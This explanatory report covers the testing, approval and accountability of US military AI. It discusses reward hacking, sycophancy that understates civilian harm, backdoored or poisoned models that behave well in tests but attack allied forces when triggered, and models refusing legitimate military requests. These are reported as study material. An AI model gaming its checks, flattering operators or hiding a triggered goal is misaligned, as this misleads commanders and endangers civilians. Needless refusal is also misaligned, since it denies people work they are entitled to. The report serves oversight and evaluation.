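# Testing military AI for misalignment, and accountability when it fails

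## What imperfect alignment means in military AI, and why it is being accepted

Military AI includes software that finds targets in drone video, weapons that pick their own targets, and chatbots that draft intelligence reports. Armed forces test these systems before relying on them, as they test aircraft and missiles. But modern AI learns its behaviour from data, and even its developers cannot fully predict what it will do. In January 2026, the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, issued a strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders and senior officials to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

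The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", just before an order for monthly figures on how fast projects deploy. The memo does not define alignment, and the word can be read in at least two ways.

On a narrow reading, "imperfect alignment" concerns the values that a chatbot expresses. DoD's own lexicon supports this reading. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, applies the term "alignment" only to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and defines it as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". Its entry for "alignment problem" concerns answers that do not match people's moral or aesthetic preferences. Hegseth's memo also supports the narrow reading, because a later paragraph bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. An imperfectly aligned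 model would then be one whose opinions are slightly off, and few commanders would give up much speed to avoid that.

In the broad sense, alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers and authorised users intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term in roughly this way and takes Hegseth's sentence to be about it. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong thing is then imperfectly aligned. The memo's scope favours this broad reading. "Speed Wins" applies to all seven of the memo's lead projects, including Agent Network, which is to develop AI for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The lexicon's definition would exclude a drone's target-recognition software,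 although that software can learn a wrong aim as easily as a chatbot can.

### Four sources of failure

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues an aim other than the intended one. A system that is not misaligned can still contribute to a disaster if it is unreliable, receives wrong input data or is compromised by an adversary, so these causes need to be distinguished from misalignment.

Unreliability means errors that a system makes while pursuing the intended aim. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), relaying a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, reports that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the 2026 war with Iran because an intelligence report placed components for nuclear weapons on board. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.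 According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst, at Special Operations Command, queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Military aircraft were in the air before anyone closely examined the underlying intelligence.

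Wrong input data can make a system fail even when the system itself has no fault. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the most likely explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is that intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had become a school.

An adversary can also corrupt a system. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe three ways this could happen. The adversary may poison the training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour, feed false sensor readings to a working system, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but targets allied forces when triggered. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, but the military versions are projections.

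A military AI system can become misaligned without any enemy interference. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system whose overseers unintentionally reward the wrong thing during training, so that it learns to prioritize easily confirmed, low-value targets over important ones. The best-known story of this kind is also hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone, trained to destroy missile sites, that attacked the human operator who sometimes held it back. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), the story caused a media frenzy, but it was a thought experiment and no such simulation had taken place.

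A false report about a ship's cargo could come from any of the four causes: a plain mistake, a forged manifest, a poisoned model, or a model that has learned that analysts reward striking findings. The public facts about the Chinese ship fit unreliability best, but they do not rule out the other three. The cause matters because each one needs a different fix. Updating old maps corrects the errors they cause, and a more capable model will usually make fewer plain mistakes. But CNAS argues that greater capability can make misalignment more harmful, because a system that has learned to target the wrong things gets better at finding them.

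### How training can produce the wrong aim

In conventional software, programmers write the rules, so when something goes wrong, engineers can trace the program step by step to the faulty instruction. CNAS gives the example of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which failed in 1991 to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace the failure to an error in the code of the battery's timing system.

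A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has no such list of rules. Developers start with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed in an example, such as an aerial photograph labelled "tank", compare the network's answer with the label, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with an enormous number of examples. The finished network may recognise tanks very well, but its criteria for a tank are not written down in any of its parameters, which can number in the trillions. Engineers have to infer those criteria largely from the network's behaviour in the cases they tried, which is an uncertain guide to how it will behave in others.

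CNAS describes two ways this process gives a system a wrong aim that looks right. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. A military equivalent would be a model that learns to make its analysis look rigorous, whether or not it is, because reviewers reward analysis that looks rigorous. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add sycophancy, in which a system tells its operators what they want to hear, for instance by understating the expected civilian harm from a strike.

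In goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing, but training conditions vary too little to separate it from something else that always accompanies it. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin in a video-game-like obstacle course. The coin was always at the far right during training, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right-hand edge. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a military system rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine may similarly perform badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

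Tests can miss the two mechanisms for different reasons. When a system games its score, testers who use the same score will repeat the developers' mistake, so they need an independent check on whether the task was done. When a goal has misgeneralised, the score may be sound, and the problem lies in the test conditions. More courses with the coin on the right would only have produced more passes. A test can reveal the problem only if the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different actions, and testers have to think of that difference beforehand.

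Until recently, AI was not capable enough for consequential military work. The CNAS paper argues that as capability improves, trust will decide what armed forces can use. Several things make this trust harder to earn. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks but also for exploiting any loophole that scores well. War is full of deception and unfamiliar situations, the conditions in which a model's hidden misaligned goal is most likely to show. Commercial developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military users need them to withhold secrets, deceive enemies and support the use of force, all within authorised limits.

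The evidence for this argument comes mostly from laboratories. CNAS concedes that critics have reasonably called some of the scenarios unrealistic, that researchers have so far seen worse behaviour in experiments than in deployed systems, and that few have studied whether a military setting changes a model's tendencies. The paper makes a good case that misalignment could enter a military system unnoticed, but it does not show how often that has happened.

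### The systems at issue

The danger depends on how much stands between a model's output and its effect. Target-recognition software only labels objects in images and video, and a person or another program decides what to do about them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, such software picked out a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home; the military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but people decided whether it was a threat. Shabibi found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the number of strikes it assisted remains classified, so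 the software's effect is hard to isolate.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so a recognition error can lead to a strike with no person judging the target first.

A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises while a person formally makes the decision. Many now contain large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape the commander's choice, because the commander picks from a list the software has already sorted. A bias in the model could therefore tilt decisions that people believe to be their own. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) mentions a King's College London study in which chatbots playing a war game almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. A game cannot show what a model would recommend in a real headquarters, but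 testers can check for the same tendency.

AI agents can act as well as advise. The Chief Digital and AI Office defines an agent as a program that relies on a language model for complex tasks requiring planning and external tools. An agent may search files, write a message and send it, so it can pursue a wrong aim through many steps before anyone checks. Office work can carry high stakes too. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told Congress that during the Iran war his troops used AI "bots" to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). An error in that conversion could expose an intelligence source.

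The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines several of these technologies. It grew out of Project Maven, which DoD founded in 2017 to analyse drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains the workflow. The platform gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result in the same interface. Language models let users question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude filled this role until DoD started replacing it after a dispute over permitted uses.

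US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 air campaign against Iran, according to Central Command figures in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS says that is ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Maven was in use for these strikes, but nobody has published how many of the targets the software proposed. Even a rare fault adds up at this scale. A 1% error rate, used here only as an illustration, would have meant 130 wrong strikes.

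### The case for speed

Hegseth argues in the memo that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that whoever learns and updates fastest will win. He therefore ordered arrangements to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He defended the policy in the Senate by saying "We absolutely have to stay ahead", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Stanley goes further and denies that caution is the safe choice. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), he calls the way DoD has always worked "the most risky course of action".

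Experience in Iran has strengthened this view inside the department. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The published evidence of success is mainly about speed and labour. CSIS cites exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison shows a large gain in productivity, but not how often either group chose the wrong target.

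Delay does carry risks, and CNAS itself calls the urgency of US policy appropriate. But Hegseth's memo compares the risk of moving too slowly with the risk of imperfect alignment without estimating either. He ordered regular measurement of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, along with benchmarks for "model objectivity", but no measurement of whether systems pursue their intended aims. DoD will find out quickly if it is moving too slowly, but it has no comparable measure of misalignment.

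The memo's remedy for mistakes is "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". This suits faults that people can see. After the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, officials knew that something had gone wrong and could change their procedures. When a system has learned the wrong aim but still scores well, they see no failure to correct. Stanley's answer, in the Breaking Defense report, is a human-machine team in which people reduce errors by supplying context and legal judgement. The analyst with the chatbot was part of such a team, but the protection it offers depends on the operator having enough time and independent information.

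In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) welcome the removal of old barriers but argue that rushed evaluation will slow the adoption the policy is meant to speed up. They expect operators to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They also note that DoD missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of the lead projects. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 kept the 30-day pace and named assurance, the work of making AI reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but it assigned that work to no particular office and directed no money to it.

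DoD has thus accepted a risk without stating how large it is, which leaves two questions. The first is which failures a limited number of trials can show to be rare, under what conditions and with what confidence. The second is who is accountable, in the chain of command and in law, for the failures that testing misses.

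## Stating what the system must and must not do

Testers cannot measure alignment until somebody writes down what the system is meant to do. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a proposal for judging when military AI is ready for use, defines intended behaviour by the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. Rules of engagement are the orders that govern when and how troops may use force. According to the paper, current methods, such as scenario tests and checklists, will probably only partly assess whether a system is aligned with these goals, constraints and rules.

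Testers cannot make up for a vague specification by testing every case. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are hard to predict and sensitive to small changes in the input. It therefore gives testers a larger part in drafting requirements, so that each one can be tested in practice. A requirement such as "The system must be safe" would be too vague. The guidebook leaves the problems specific to generative AI to later editions.

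To write a testable specification, a programme first defines the operating envelope, meaning the places, targets, weather, tempo and enemy behaviour for which it wants the system approved. It then lists the outcomes that would be hazardous inside that envelope, chooses a measure for each, and sets the highest rate it will tolerate. No finite number of tests can confirm that a system meets a tolerated rate of zero.

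### A worked example

The running example is a hypothetical decision-support system that nominates targets from drone and satellite imagery and from written intelligence reports. All figures for it are illustrative. The most similar real system is the Maven Smart System.

The envelope covers one coastal region of farmland and small towns, in daylight and with little cloud. The system may nominate mobile missile launchers, radars and artillery pieces, but never buildings or people. It produces up to 100 nominations a day, and an analyst checks each one before it reaches a commander. The envelope includes enemy use of camouflage and familiar kinds of decoy, but excludes tampering with the system's data. If the fighting moves into a city, the test results no longer apply.

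Approval also covers only one version of the model on one type of computer. This restriction matters because engineers compress models to fit modest hardware in the field. In *WARBENCH*, a set of military scenarios for language models (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compressing a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reduced its rate of compliance with the law of war from 31.0% to 7.5%.

Inside the envelope, the system must find at least 80% of the targets that experienced analysts find in the same material. Without this minimum, a system that nominated nothing would pass every safety test. The specification then names four classes of failure.

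| Failure class | What testers count | Tolerated rate (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected site nominated | The nominated point lies within the grounds of a hospital, school, place of worship or other listed site | 1 in 10,000 nominations |
| Stale data used | The newest evidence for the target's position is more than six hours old | 1 in 100 nominations |
| Instruction ignored | The nomination breaks a lawful written instruction in force at the time, such as "nothing north of the river" | 1 in 1,000 nominations |
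| Source invented | The nomination cites a report that does not exist or does not contain the stated fact | 1 in 1,000 nominations |

Testers need to check each measure against data that the system does not use. If they check for protected sites against the system's own map, they will miss every school that the map omits. Such an omission is the most likely explanation for the strike on the school in Minab.

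A tolerated error rate also means little without the number of nominations expected each day. At 100 nominations a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows the system to nominate one protected site about every 100 days. At the pace of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, it would allow about one a month. How severe each harm is and which official accepts the remaining risk are matters for the decision to field the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that DoD standardise its AI safety thresholds for procurement, which would stop each programme from choosing whatever rate its product can meet.

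Testers cannot tell misalignment from unreliability using these counts. A system may use stale data because it misread a date, or because it learned in training that clear pictures earn approval. To tell which, testers can give it a sharp old image of a missile launcher and a blurred recent one that shows an empty field. A system that pursues the intended aim will drop the target. An unreliable system will occasionally nominate an empty field or drop a real target, while one that has learned to prefer clear pictures will keep nominating the empty field. The specification should require some cases of this kind.

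### Turning the law into test items

The example rule avoids legal judgement by being stricter than the law. It treats a launcher parked in a school yard as protected, although a school can become a lawful target if an enemy fights from it. A tester can score the rule with a map, but a commander deciding whether to attack the launcher has to apply the law itself.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) sets out the three main tests from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires armed forces to direct operations only against military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to avoid or minimise civilian harm. The treaty gives no unit for military advantage and no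 numerical threshold for excessive harm. It also binds people rather than software, so testing a system can show only whether it tends to propose actions that would be unlawful if a person approved them.

The simplest kind of test checks whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and DoD's ethics regulation. In one question, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. This restates the law but leaves open whether 15 deaths would be excessive. The best models answered 95.4% of the questions correctly, but Johns and colleagues warn against treating such scores as evidence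 that a model is ready for autonomous use.

Li and colleagues scored what models recommended in 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Three experts in military law first broke each legal principle into a checklist. The checklist for proportionality compares expected advantage with expected harm in light of past cases. Other language models then used the checklists to mark the answers. Compliance ranged from 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and disproportionate force was the most common violation. The method makes scoring consistent, but the experts still had to make the hard judgements when they wrote the checklists, and other experts might have made them differently.

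Drinkall separates legal rules by whether testers can count violations of them. In his simulations, a model plays six nations in a crisis and picks actions over 14 turns. A strike on a purely civilian target crosses a "red line". Strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses fall into a "grey zone", and for these he records how often the model chooses them and how many civilian casualties it appears to accept. Across 90 runs of three models, all since superseded, LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per run and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average expected casualties per grey-zone or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that would not show up in tests made of single questions.

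US forces have for years used numerical thresholds to determine who must judge whether a strike is proportionate. Drinkall notes that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. A strike below that threshold could still be unlawful. A specification can use a threshold the same way by requiring the nomination system to flag every nomination with more than a stated number of civilians nearby. The system need not decide what is proportionate, and testers can count the nominations it fails to flag. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a similar division, in which simulations score the ethical principles that have workable metrics and the commander assesses the others.

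DoD's most ambitious attempt to quantify ethics is ASIMOV, a programme of its research agency DARPA. In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it (DARPA, 2024). "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis.

One public result of DARPA-funded work on this problem is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not name ASIMOV, but several of the researchers work for Kitware, one of ASIMOV's contractors. Diller and colleagues started from five principles for military AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They broke these down into 135 "observables", events that a simulator can log, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. They then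 ran a simple search drone of their own through 215 variations of a mission to find equipment such as a mobile radar. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its task, so it would have passed a test of mission success alone. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in easy scenarios, and Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely.

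Their scoring has weaknesses that a buyer would need to know about. Much of the "ethical difficulty" is how hard it is for the drone to see, and their worked example grades vehicle detection by rain, fog, altitude and time of day. A run's score is the difficulty of the easiest check the drone passed, reported beside the share of checks passed. In another of their examples, a drone that passes checks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest check, the share passed falls to two-thirds but the score rises to 50, so anyone who reads only the score will prefer the worse run.

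### Whose intent counts

Each of these tests assumes a view about whose intent the system should follow. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes testing models as if they were junior staff officers, on how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. But armies also expect officers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and the company that trained the model may have set its own limits. CNAS notes that leading developers now write specifications that rank whose instructions take priority. A commander may disagree with the developer's ranking.

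The conflict is clearest when a model refuses a request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts requesting violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Refusal is a safeguard in these cases, and most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured the opposite case, in which models refuse legitimate requests. US Army veterans wrote 221 such requests, of kinds that soldiers commonly make. Of the 31 public models tested, the one that refused most often refused 98.2% of the requests outright, and even the one that answered most often answered only 66.7%. The veterans chose requests that a model might treat as unsafe, so these figures do not show how often models refuse ordinary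 military work. Johns and colleagues had screened violent content out of their multiple-choice questions, and no model refused more than 1.7% of those.

A high refusal rate is also a poor sign of legal judgement. Among the strongest models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios and complied with the law in 88.5% of its decisions, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% and complied in 92.0%. The three smallest models rarely refused and broke the law most often, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling refusal and compliance completely decoupled. But commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused comparably violent ones set in the former Soviet Union, which suggests that models react to sensitive topics more than to illegality.

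Removing refusals has side effects. FitzGerald and colleagues altered a military model made by their own company, EdgeRunner AI, and its answer rate on the veterans' requests rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Its scores on military tasks fell by 2% on average, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid popular misconceptions, fell by 13%. The altered model also refused only 57% of a separate set of harmful non-military requests, compared with 95% for the least altered version. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered scores on military tasks by 14%. The team, whose company is in this business, concludes that developers should build military models without this safety training from the start. The team's benchmarks cover legitimate requests and general skill, so they don't show whether the altered model would still refuse an unlawful order.

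A specification therefore needs two refusal tests, one with lawful requests that the system must answer and one with unlawful requests that it must decline. The specification must also define which duty prevails when two conflict. If an officer orders the nomination system to nominate a working clinic as a target, the system should decline and give the reason, and testers should not record the refusal as an ignored instruction.

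### Model objectivity as a rival specification

DoD has chosen to measure a different property first, "model objectivity". Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes, gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for it as a primary procurement criterion. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October, DoD's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

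A benchmark for factual accuracy could catch sources that a military model invents. But *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, points out that the memo makes objectivity a primary standard without defining it. A critic quoted by the R Street Institute asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first. These judgments depend on incomplete evidence and a commander's priorities, so testers have no neutral answer to compare them with. They could instead check whether events that a model rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

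Testing for objectivity would also leave most of the example's specification untested. A model can be politically neutral and still nominate a clinic as a target, rely on yesterday's image or ignore an order to stay south of the river. The same paragraph of the memo calls for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military use, which is mainly a matter of contract terms. But if a supplier responds by removing the model's refusals, the TruthfulQA result suggests that the model may become less truthful, and so less objective by the memo's own standard. Suppliers will train their models to do well on whatever benchmark decides the sale, so if it rewards a neutral tone, they have a reason to improve the tone whether or not the targeting improves.

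## Who tests and approves a system before it is fielded

In the United States, a new weapon may need approval at five stages before its first use: developmental testing, operational testing, a legal review, a senior review if it is autonomous, and a security check before it joins a military network. Different officials control each stage and ask for different evidence. Some stages are required by statute, which only Congress can change, and others by DoD policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. This distinction has been important since January 2026 because the board that Hegseth set up can waive only the policy requirements.

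### The five approvals

Developmental testing looks for faults and checks that a system meets its specification. The programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the system on time and within budget, oversees this testing and relies heavily on the contractor's data. The evidence comes from component tests, simulations and trials on a range. For the target-nomination system in the worked example, testers would first count stale images and invented sources at this stage. DoD policy sets the detailed requirements, while the department's 2025 guidebook on testing AI is advisory. No statute sets a score that an AI model must reach.

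A manager with a deadline has reasons to accept weak results, so Congress put someone outside the programmes in charge of judging the next stage, operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions. Each service has its own agency to run the trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, approves the test plans of major programmes. Federal law bars a major programme from going beyond a small first production run until this testing is complete. The director must then report to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. DoD may still buy a weapon that gets a bad report, but it cannot withhold the report from Congress.

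The law defines a major programme mainly by cost, although the director can designate others. Programmes that use DoD's fast-track route for software do not automatically count as major, however much they cost. An AI model that the department rents from a commercial supplier may never become a weapons programme.

In the legal review, military lawyers assess whether the weapon is lawful in its intended use. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. DoD policy requires this review, but no US statute does. The lawyers can't judge whether an autonomous weapon is able to distinguish a tank from a bus without test results showing how often it confuses them. Commanders and their legal advisers remain responsible for judging particular strikes.

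Autonomous weapons also need a senior review under DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The programme must show these officials that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, stays within set limits of time and area, and resists tampering. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

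The directive's central standard is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no formal definition, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. But testers have nothing to measure until a programme defines the standard in concrete terms, such as the number of seconds an operator has to stop an attack.

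Outsiders also cannot tell how strictly the three officials apply the standard, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon. DoD repeatedly declined to name any weapon in connection with the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

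The last approval is an authority to operate, which a system needs before it can run on a military network. A designated official reviews the system's security controls and known vulnerabilities, then formally accepts the remaining risk. Federal law requires agencies to secure their information systems, and DoD policy sets out most of the procedure. The official mainly checks whether an intruder could steal data, alter the system or shut it down. Because a wrong answer is not a security breach, a model that misreads ship manifests can pass this check.

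For many commercial language models, this security check is the main formal hurdle. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 DoD raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

### Which systems escape which approval

The table compares an autonomous attack drone with the target-nomination system from the worked example.

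| Approval | Legal basis | Autonomous attack drone | Target-nomination system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Mostly policy | Yes | Yes if DoD runs it as a programme; possibly very little if DoD rents a finished model |
| Operational testing under the director | Statute, for major programmes | Only if costly enough or designated | Only if designated or treated as a major programme |
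| Legal review | Policy | Yes | Only if the lawyers treat it as a weapon |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Policy, with a waiver for urgent need | Yes | No |
| Authority to operate | Statute and policy | Yes | Yes |

The largest gap is in the review of decision-support systems. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", according to the unofficial copy in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It therefore does not cover software that ranks targets for a person, however strongly the ranking influences that person's choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that DoD is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general models) inside an autonomous weapon. Going by the public record, the models whose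 aims are hardest to verify are used in the systems that need no senior review. The directive would not have required such a review for Maven's part in the 2026 strikes on Iran.

A weapon can also be exempt from the senior review because of how troops are told to use it. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and such weapons do not need the three officials' approval. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril, can carry out an entire attack on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, although the same hardware and software could strike without an operator. A change of orders or settings could therefore mean that a previously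 exempt weapon needs the review.

The term "specific target group" is also hard to apply. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a case in which an officer sends a swarm of drones after such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the software is arguably choosing the targets, even though the officer approved the mission. Testers who had tried the swarm only against intact formations would know little about how it behaves in such a search.

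The directive also exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. It does not bind agencies outside DoD. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that this leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones for years.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the main gap by treating the targeting software itself as a weapon system. The review would then cover the step where targets are now chosen. But three of the department's most senior officials could hardly approve every update to software with more than 100,000 users. To work, the proposal would have to separate the functions that nominate targets from those that file reports, and require senior review only for large changes to the target-nominating functions.

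### The cuts to operational testing

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He cited an internal review that found redundant work beyond what the law requires, and said the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The department argued that this extra work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

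In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), the two previous directors, Schmidt and Guertin, give a larger figure for the cut, 80% of the office's resources, and say that support contractors were leaving along with experienced civilian testers. The department then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds in its request for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The director's legal duties did not shrink with the staff. The law still requires someone to sign a report on a weapon, but it does not ensure that the office has enough people to watch the trials and check the data behind that report.

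Schmidt and Guertin agree with Hegseth that testing has to become faster. They want less reliance on huge trials followed by months of repairs, and more use of simulation, automated testing and small updates that troops try out as each one arrives. But they argue that if the department dismisses its testers before reliable automated tools exist, it will have neither. They also say that independent trials have repeatedly exposed serious flaws that demonstrations and contractors' reports missed. Like Kane and Chaudhry, they expect weaker testing to slow adoption in the end.

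Both men ran the office they are defending, and they give no count of the failures it caught or the delays it caused. Their claim about slower adoption is also hard to reconcile with Maven, whose users doubled in eight months of 2026. Commanders seem willing to adopt AI software without waiting for an independent assessment. The former directors argue more convincingly that troops may trust an AI system too much as well as too little. Rapid adoption is reassuring only if users have good grounds for their trust, and operational testing is one of the few ways to find out whether they do.

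The office also judges whether the simulated enemy in a contractor's automated tests is clever enough. Software can run thousands of simulated missions overnight, but it cannot easily replace this judgment, which should come from someone who is not answerable to the programme under test.

### The Barrier Removal Board and the president's memorandum

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive policy on testing, contracting and hiring, Kane and Chaudhry report. It cannot excuse a major programme from operational testing, because the law requires that testing. It can waive much of the policy on developmental testing, and the parts of the network approval that go beyond the security statute. Directive 3000.09 is also policy, but it has its own waiver procedure, and it is unclear from the public documents whether the board could bypass that procedure.

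The board's limits therefore depend on whether a test is required by statute or only by policy, which is a poor guide to risk. Statute still requires a test for an expensive aircraft with a little AI in it, but it may not require any test of how well a cheap language model performs, even if the model helps choose thousands of targets.

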